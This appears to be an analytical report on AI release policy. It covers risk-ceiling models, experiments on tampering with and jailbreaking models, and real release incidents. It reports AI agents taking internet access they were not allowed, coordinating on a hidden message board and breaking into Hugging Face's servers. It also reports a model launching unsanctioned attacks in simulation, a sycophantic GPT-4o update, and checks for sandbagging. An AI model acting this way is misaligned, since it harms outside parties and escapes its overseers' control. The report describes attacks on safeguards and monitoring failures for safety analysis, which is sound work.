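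Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs strong assumptions about how likely disasters are and how much people dislike them. If the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k and relative risk aversion is α, expected utility is finite whenever k + 2 is greater than α. The theorem also assumes that zero consumption is infinitely bad, which Nordhaus finds unrealistic because a society that believed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision.

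He also points out that the theorem contains no policy choice. An infinite expected loss doesn't determine which policy is best, and the best policy may still be well defined. The example supports this, because the developer should still build until q × P(D > s) is 1, which gives 100 units for hosted access and 1,000 for open weights. These amounts don't depend on where anyone cuts off the extreme scenarios.

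The choice of tier depends on the maximum number of units a model could need. If that maximum were 10,000, publishing would cost about 2,740 more than hosting. If it were a million, the difference would be about 6,890. With no maximum, no finite benefit could justify publishing or even hosting. Nordhaus's reply therefore works better for deciding how much to build than for deciding whether to release.

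For climate change, Nordhaus also used records of the ancient climate to put an upper bound on how strongly the planet warms, and found that past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough to trigger the theorem. There is no comparable record for AI models more capable than any before them, so assessments of those models depend more on assumptions about the worst case.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

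Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies worst-case reasoning to a different unknown, how much protection a month of safety research provides. The danger in his model is the most extreme misbehaviour, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, after which no recourse is possible. The decision covers developing stronger models as well as releasing them.

A regulator wants to guarantee two limits. The *risk ceiling* caps the monthly chance of catastrophe at every point. The *development deadline* caps how late each level of capability may arrive, so that a rival doesn't overtake the lab. The regulator must commit to a rule before learning how productive safety research is, and the rule must meet both limits for every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit also protects against a worst case, but there the uncertainty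 is about what the developer knows.

The lab divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. If F is capability, F′ is the speed at which it rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, the monthly hazard is:

[h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running a model as capable as the current one, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model. Safety knowledge reduces both, and in the basic version, knowledge gained from early models is just as effective for later ones.

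Gan's scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Gan measures productivity relative to a value fitted to make the model reproduce one group's forecasts. At that productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes about three months and the whole task takes 17.2 months.

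The deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. If research productivity were only a times the fitted value, the task would take 17.2/a months, which fits into 30 only if a is at least 0.57. Below that, no rule can keep both promises. The real minimum is higher, because 0.57 assumes the lab spends all its computing power on safety, and such a lab would never build the final model.

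### Learning first, then catching up

Gan proposes a rule called *learn-then-replay*. For up to 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and builds nothing stronger. It then follows its original full-speed schedule, delayed by the time it spent on that research. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so after a 12-month delay the schedule takes only an eighth of it instead of half. The lab can spend most of the rest on safety too.

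When the lab learns for a full year and uses all its spare computing power for safety research, both promises hold under this rule if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't establish whether any rule would work. At 0.69, the learning year cuts the hazard of later models by a factor of about seven, and research during the replay cuts it by a further factor of sixteen. The lab therefore makes about two fifths of the necessary progress, measured in halvings of the hazard, before it resumes development.

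At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% assumes the fitted productivity, and full speed would be even more dangerous if research were less productive. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. They lose all of that value over the first two years, because they get nothing until the final model is finished in month 30.

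| Rule | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of learning, 40% to safety afterwards | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |
| 12 months of learning, the usual 5% to safety afterwards | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |

Evidence about productivity is therefore valuable. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the fitted value could use the second rule instead of the first and save customers almost 9% of five years' services. This saving resembles the expected value of perfect information in the safeguard example, except that the regulator needs only a lower bound on productivity.

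The scenario's main inputs are the judgments of one AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year of delay that a rival's progress allows, and an estimate that strict oversight would cut the risk to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the 40%, on his own assumption that the oversight amounts to a 12-month pause. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower median probabilities for this kind of outcome, from 5% to 10%. Lower probabilities leave the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If full-speed development took 36 months, the two figures would fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers would lose 43% of five years' services under the first rule.

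The ceiling is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. It allows a hazard of about 4.9% per month across three companies. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The learn-then-replay rules do much better because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

### When safety work should not come first

In this formal model, early safety research protects every later AI model, and the lab does it while its current AI model is still fairly safe to run. If the lab waits, however, stronger models could make its safety research more productive, and its findings may be more relevant to the final model.

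Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research into safety. Starting at once is best if early knowledge keeps its full value, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end but productivity stays constant, the best start is month 2.1, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. Waiting makes much difference only if half of the knowledge becomes useless and productivity also triples. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

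A ceiling limits when the pause can start. In the last case, the lab can't meet the scenario's own ceiling with this kind of pause, no matter when it starts. If the ceiling were about three times as high, the pause would have to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one would start after the lab had already broken the ceiling.

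Slowing down can even be harmful if safety research achieves very little, because the lab spends longer running dangerous models without making them safer. When safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to a small fixed share of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. A risk ceiling can also increase the risk. When Gan halves productivity while keeping the full-speed risk at 75%, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling takes 25 extra months and ends up with a risk of about 82%. A regulator that fixed the length of the pause instead would keep to the deadline but could no longer guarantee how dangerous the models would be.

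## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

In the safeguard example, the expected cost of publishing a model's weights ranges from 97.5 to 1,000, depending on how much of the safeguards' effect survives. The expected cost of hosted access depends more on the recourse cost q. Researchers have tested parts of both by attacking models under controlled conditions. Open weights did much worse than hosted access in these tests, with one partial exception.

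### Refusal training in open models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) broadly tested tampering, or changing a model's weights or internal signals after release. They tampered with 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which other researchers had hardened against tampering. They used nine methods, two of which imitated a customer adapting the model for harmless work. For each combination of model and method, they searched for the most damaging settings, but discarded any that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Otherwise an attack could look successful when the model complied with harmful requests but was too impaired to give useful answers.

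Each reply to a harmful request received a score from 0, for no harmful help, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, a model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer. Even the harmless adaptations raised the scores somewhat.

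Hardening barely helped. One hardened model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the original's, but it got only about 18% on the knowledge test before anyone tampered with it, compared with 45% for the original. A developer that shipped it would lose much of the benefit of releasing a model. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models. After tuning, one defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weak attack that used little training and mostly harmless data, but none of the defences withstood a full-strength attack.

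Inventors of these defences often report that their defences survive thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small update to the weights. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people test them. An inventor's own durability figure may therefore be an unreliable basis for deciding whether to publish the weights.

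Refusals can still stop people who don't tamper with the model. In the safeguard example, publishing leads to a loss of 190 if tamperers account for half of the potential harm, and 750 if they account for 90%.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found the partial exception. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment Corrections*.) They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on a set filtered to remove documents that might teach dangerous biology. The stricter of two filters removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the models trained on filtered data did no worse on unrelated subjects.

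O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. They measured the models' knowledge with fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much training as defences added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the other defences.

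An attacker could easily afford the computing, since each of these runs took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. The biology documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to create, and really dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. The safeguard therefore probably works best where the relevant knowledge is scarce.

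A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second defence prevented this at first, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

In the safeguard example, this limits how much protection a developer can buy. Suppose filtering can supply at most 80 units of protection, and no other safeguard survives publication. The developer should build all 80, and its expected cost is 120. If filtering can supply only 50, the expected cost is 300, however much money the developer has.

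Filtering training data probably works better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. It also looks poorly suited to preventing hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful. The evidence covers small models, one subject and mostly multiple-choice questions, so it may not carry over to a model like GLM-5.3.

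### Testing the model as if every safeguard had failed

A developer can instead assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They considered an attacker with expert staff, a computing budget of over a million dollars and good data, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

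The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

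The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test where the two could be compared, and neither model could get through a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models had not reached the High threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to the decision to publish.

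A test like this estimates D, the amount of safeguarding the model will turn out to need, and sets the surviving share of safeguards to zero. If the test shows that D is equally likely to be anything from 0 to M, the average loss is 10M from publishing without working safeguards and 0.75M from hosting. With M at 100, the difference is 925, compared with 22.5 when safeguards survive in full. To reduce the difference to 22.5 without surviving safeguards, the test would have to show that M is at most about 2.4. A developer that relies on this argument alone therefore needs strong evidence that its model is close to harmless.

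Wallace and colleagues mainly asked what gpt-oss would add to the open models people could already download, which made release easier to justify. On most biology tests, another open model already did about as well as the released version. They admit that this reasoning can fail when developers repeat it, because small increases from successive releases could add up to a dangerous level.

They may also have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was limited, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. But they didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

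Their results also suggest that partial filtering achieves little. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. After refusals were trained away in both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as would be expected from o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had no such cut in its data. Models can apparently learn a subject from much less than the available text, so a developer may need to remove nearly all of it to see any benefit.

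Few developers test their models with hostile retraining before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review, lists gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such a test. However, Thinking Machines did test its Inkling models after removing their refusals.

### Hours and dollars to break a hosted model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hosted models by measuring how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", which works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found one in every system it had tested. However, in two tests of biological safeguards on models released six months apart, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven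 hours.

Safeguards improved more slowly outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of AISI's work, reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. It also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, so developers can't expect robustness to improve without working on it.

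A criminal would probably need longer than AISI to find a jailbreak. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with fewer guardrails, and access to its monitors' reasoning, and also switched off some enforcement. An outsider has none of these advantages and risks losing their account. But once someone finds a jailbreak, others may be able to copy it in minutes.

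Anthropic has run larger trials of its classifiers, models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version cut the success rate of a sample of attacks from about 14% to 0.5%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had people attack four later setups. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it drew harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

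| Setup | High-risk flaws per million attempts | User requests refused | Running cost (first setup = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A screen built into the model, then a stronger classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

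The last row is based on a single flaw, found in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. If the newest setup had been as weak as the first, the testers would have expected to find 3.7 flaws, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Robustness has therefore probably improved, while the fall in running cost is certain. Experts outside the trial found universal jailbreaks for the third setup, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

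Safeguards also vary widely between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four hosted models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. It estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the domains it tested and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many successful jailbreaks. As with open weights, the availability of a model with weaker safeguards limits how much harm a developer's own safeguards can prevent.

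### The price of false refusals

Safeguards can also refuse legitimate requests, which lowers the benefit of releasing the model. Anthropic's first published classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real user requests and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues tested the newest setup on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals is lower still.

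In the safeguard example, damage of 0.5 per surplus unit led a hosting developer to build 40 units, for a total expected cost of 80. If less annoying safeguards reduce the damage in proportion to Anthropic's refusal rate, to about 0.07, the developer should build 48 units, and its total expected cost falls to about 76.

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the built-in screen flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If a model refused 0.05% of all requests, and every refusal went to biologists who made 1% of the requests, it would refuse one in 20 of theirs. Those users may also gain the most from a capable model.

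One solution is to be stricter with some users than with others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Treating users differently extends the idea of release tiers to users of the same hosted model, but it only works if the company flags the right people.

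On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against someone who tries once. But if ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time against Astra and almost always against the older model. Monitoring that detects the failed attempts may therefore matter as much as a higher refusal rate.

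### How fast repair has to be

A hosting developer can patch a reported jailbreak, but the patch may not last. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The security company Penligent reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI patched the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI now tests new models against old jailbreaks, which at least guards against patched flaws returning.

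These accounts show how quickly testers found flaws, but not how quickly OpenAI fixed them, which greatly affects how long jailbreaks remain usable. The table shows the share of time one expert would have a working jailbreak, assuming the expert searches without a break, the developer learns of each jailbreak as soon as it works, and the search starts again after each fix.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Repair takes an hour | Repair takes a day | Repair takes a week |
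|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (AISI's earlier biology test) | 86% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 7 hours (AISI's later biology test) | 13% | 77% | 96% |
| 1,736 hours (all testers in Anthropic's last trial) | Under 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The three tests used different standards, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, fast repair does little for a model that people can break in minutes. The two-stage program treats early safeguards and later repairs as substitutes, but against attackers who keep trying they are also complements, because strong early safeguards give each repair time to be useful.

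Faster repair lowers q by shortening the period of harm. Suppose a hosting developer's q of 2 consists of 0.8 for engineering work and 1.2 for harm over four days. Cutting the four days to one lowers q to 1.1 and the minimum expected cost from 75 to about 55. But if only half of the fixes hold, q doubles to 2.2 and the cost rises to 77, slightly more than it was with the slower repair. A developer should therefore record how often its fixes hold as well as how fast it makes them.

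### Deterrence and rare misbehaviour

None of these tests measures how many people safeguards deter. Testers keep going because breaking the model is their job, but real misusers have different motives and may give up early. Suppose the time would-be misusers will spend follows an exponential distribution, so that most give up early and a few persist for much longer. If the average is one hour, safeguards that take 10 minutes to jailbreak stop 15% of them, and safeguards that take seven hours stop 99.9%. If the average is 20 hours, the seven-hour safeguards stop only 30%. AISI's measurements would be the same in both cases, but a developer would need very different amounts of other protection.

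The people who persist despite a safeguard may do most of the harm. A safeguard that stops 99% of misusers could leave the total damage almost unchanged if the remaining 1% are skilled groups with serious plans. AISI expects strong safeguards to delay dangerous uses rather than prevent them all, because matching a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. It sees the delay as a chance for society to prepare.

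Misbehaviour by the model itself raises a different problem. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it would carry out forbidden attacks while working on a hacking evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so the attacks harmed nobody. AISI also switched off the classifiers that might have blocked the attacks, to see what the model would attempt. The test therefore gives a reason for caution, but no estimate of how often such attacks would succeed in real use.

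Small samples can also miss rare behaviour that would occur often once millions of people use a model. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI searched over 2,700 test transcripts for models deliberately underperforming without being told to, and found no cases. Even if its monitor missed nothing, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 900. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean about 1,100 cases daily. Testing thousands more transcripts would lower the upper limit, but it wouldn't reveal problems that arise only when many copies of a model interact.

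## What actual releases revealed and what could be undone

Experiments measure how quickly a tester can break a safeguard. Past releases also show how quickly developers notice a problem and whether they can still correct it. The eight cases below run from 2019 to 2026 and cover all four release tiers.

| Case | First-stage choice | What happened next | What could be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
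| GPT-2, February 2019 | Small weights public, larger ones held back | Outsiders published a copy after six months | The later stages, until OpenAI published everything after 264 days |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Weights for approved researchers | The weights leaked after a week | Nothing, for copies already made |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Hosted, for everyone | Users found that it flattered them | OpenAI restored the old version within four days |
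| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Weights public on the first day | A researcher undid much of the safety training within about ten days | Nothing, for copies already made |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hosted, for about 50 partners | Outsiders got in on the first day | Anthropic could cut off access |
| Internal OpenAI model, May 2026 | Internal use with reduced safeguards | Its agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July | OpenAI began stopping the runs eight days later |
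| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hosted, for everyone | The government learned of a way round its safeguards | Anthropic suspended it after three days and restored it 19 days later |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosted first, weights later | Moonshot published the weights | The hosted model only, once the weights were out after 11 days |

### Publishing weights in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, on 14 February 2019. It published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a larger version in May, another in August, and the largest on 5 November.

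At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI learned something about the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from different versions of the model. The second-smallest version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next one 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so the last increase in size made little difference to how credible readers found the text. The two-period release example left out this kind of learning, in which a developer releases a weaker version of a model and extrapolates to the stronger one.

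When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was probably not the reason, because two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of that version in August, 75 days earlier, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Nobody reported a wave of misuse after that either. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, in which case the delay did little good or harm.

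Moonshot staged Kimi K3 by access tier instead of by model size. According to Commey, it opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Eleven days is enough to find crude faults but not much else. If a year of hosted use would expose a serious problem 90% of the time, at a steady rate, eleven days would expose it 7% of the time and a stage as long as GPT-2's 81% of the time. Even a short hosted stage is worth having if the developer would cancel publication after finding a serious problem. If Moonshot would have published regardless of what it found, the stage gave it time to fix the model but had no quasi-option value.

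OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 without any stages, relying instead on its tests of what an attacker could do after retraining them. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so hobbyists could start modifying it at once. Within about ten days, the researcher Jack Morris had published a version that continued text freely and had lost much of its safety training. OpenAI could do nothing about that version, but it had assumed from the start that someone would make one, so it had no need to change its estimate of the risk.

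### Two limited releases that leaked

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them, and within days programmers had a version running on ordinary laptops. In July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

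Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview failed even sooner. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic was investigating and that the group had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity.

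Meta and Anthropic each limited access to a model, and both lost control of who had it. Anthropic could still switch off its model because the intruders only had a connection to it, whereas Meta's intruders had the weights. Screening partners is therefore a weak protection by itself, and keeping the weights on the developer's own servers matters more.

The safeguard example shows roughly how much more. A partner release had a recourse cost q of 1.25 per missing unit of safeguards, and open weights had a q of 20. If partners hold the weights and there is a 4% chance of an early leak, the average q is 2, the same as for hosted access. Above 4%, giving the weights to a few partners has a higher expected cost than hosting the model for the whole public, assuming both need the same safeguards. At a 50% chance of a leak, the expected cost is about 95, almost as high as the 97.5 for publishing the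 weights. One leak isn't enough to estimate the true probability, but Meta had many recipients and each of them could copy the files, so 4% looks low for a release like LLaMA.

### What defenders fixed in nine weeks

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, and Anthropic released a public model of the same class on 9 June. The nine weeks in between are the best-documented case so far of defenders getting access before the public. The period ended with hosted access, whereas in Commey's formal model it ends with published weights.

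Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, gives these numbers for flaws rated high or critical:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical in those checks | 1,094 |
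| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers asked to receive some of the reported flaws unchecked. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Forty-five days after the launch, they had patched 75 flaws and knew of another 455. Even if they had made all 75 patches since the launch, the rest would have taken another nine months at that pace. The public release came 18 days after that count.

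Anthropic expected many more patches soon because it had given maintainers up to 90 days. It also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had made quietly. But it had not yet reported another 827 confirmed serious flaws, so the maintainers' workload was about to grow.

Companies that fix their own code did better than open-source projects. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using an older public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to open-source projects' dependence on volunteers. A defender-first window can therefore protect a well-staffed company within weeks and still leave many volunteer projects exposed when the window closes. Commey's model does not capture this difference because it uses a single deployment rate, under which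 defenders need less than five months on average. If Anthropic's explanation is right, paying more people to write and check patches might do more good than extending the window.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as a real case of their test release and recall that people used to find such restraint implausible. But Anthropic may have limited the release for a reason other than learning about risks. It described the programme mainly as a head start for defenders and chose partners with important code to protect. These partners were not a representative sample of future users, so their experience is weak evidence of how criminals would use the model.

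### Two hosted models withdrawn

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing almost anything they said. In one widely shared exchange it praised a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

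OpenAI reported on 2 May that the small group of users who piloted the update before launch had liked it, and that its other tests had also looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. A larger pilot would probably have been just as misleading, because people tend to rate flattery highly. The chance of discovering the harm depended on what OpenAI measured, whereas in Gans's model it depends only on how many people use the AI.

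The other withdrawal was larger and harder to interpret. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first public model of its class. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that no developer, itself included, yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. In the month before launch it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards. An outsider can't tell whether they finished at the last moment or the earlier statement was already out of date.

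Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and the withdrawal was a false alarm, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. The government's public explanation doesn't settle the matter. Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had spent two weeks working to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

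The order did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The corrections available to a developer that can't tell its users apart are far less precise than the list suggests. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Announcements listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page show that the company later updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives and released two newer versions of the model.

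False alarms weaken the case for hosted access, but not by much. In the two-period release example, hosting was worth 1.10 and publishing immediately was worth 0.50. Suppose a false alarm has probability f of taking a harmless hosted model offline for the whole second period. Hosting is then worth 1.10 − 0.85f, so publishing is better only if f is above 71%. If the period is a year, a 19-day outage would reduce hosting's value by only about a twentieth as much as a full-period outage.

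### Harm before any release

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved no release decision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal service |
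| 26 May | An agent gets internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | An internal team notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service; agents regain internet access and rebuild their message board |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
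| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The unauthorised internet access began 54 days before the alert that exposed the whole problem. OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to stop the model on any of those days. An earlier calculation split a hosting developer's q of 2 into 0.8 for engineering and 1.2 for four days of harm, about as long as the GPT-4o update was fully live. If harm continued at the same rate of 0.3 a day for 54 days, q would be 17, not far below the 20 assumed for open weights, and the developer should build 94 units of safeguards in advance instead of 50. This overstates the damage here, because most of the harm came near the end, but slow detection can remove most of the advantage of keeping a model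 in-house.

The early July fix failed within a day because OpenAI had treated the problem as a security fault in one service. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or what the agents were using it for. They fixed the immediate fault and restarted the evaluations, and the agents found another way through.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring, which has another AI model read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI refined the monitors used in its investigation with hindsight, and a future incident may look different. An alert is also useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, as the case of the team that noticed the behaviour in late May shows. OpenAI's safeguards for customers, which it had not applied to the evaluation, would have helped too. In a test designed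 after the incident, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Hugging Face's team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and the hosted models it first tried refused to read them. The Record reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. It also says OpenAI might not have identified the attack if Hugging Face hadn't turned to an open model. OpenAI credits its own alert in its timeline, which suggests otherwise. But Hugging Face had published its findings three days before that alert, so they could have helped OpenAI make the connection on 20 July.

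### What developers have added since 2023

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed five kinds of correction and described a process for using them, in which a developer prepares, monitors, acts, then recovers and reviews. When acting, the developer first contains the harm, for instance by disabling an account, and then fixes its cause. They wanted a very high bar for restoring a model that had proved capable of catastrophe, and they wanted outsiders to check the repair. Fable 5 went through a mild version of this, since US government researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards.

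One of the imagined incidents looks a lot like the real one, which OpenAI took weeks to handle. In the imagined one, a hosted model hacks into other users' requests to get more computing power, and an automatic limit suspends most access. Within about four hours, the security team works out that a hack has occurred, and its leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive.

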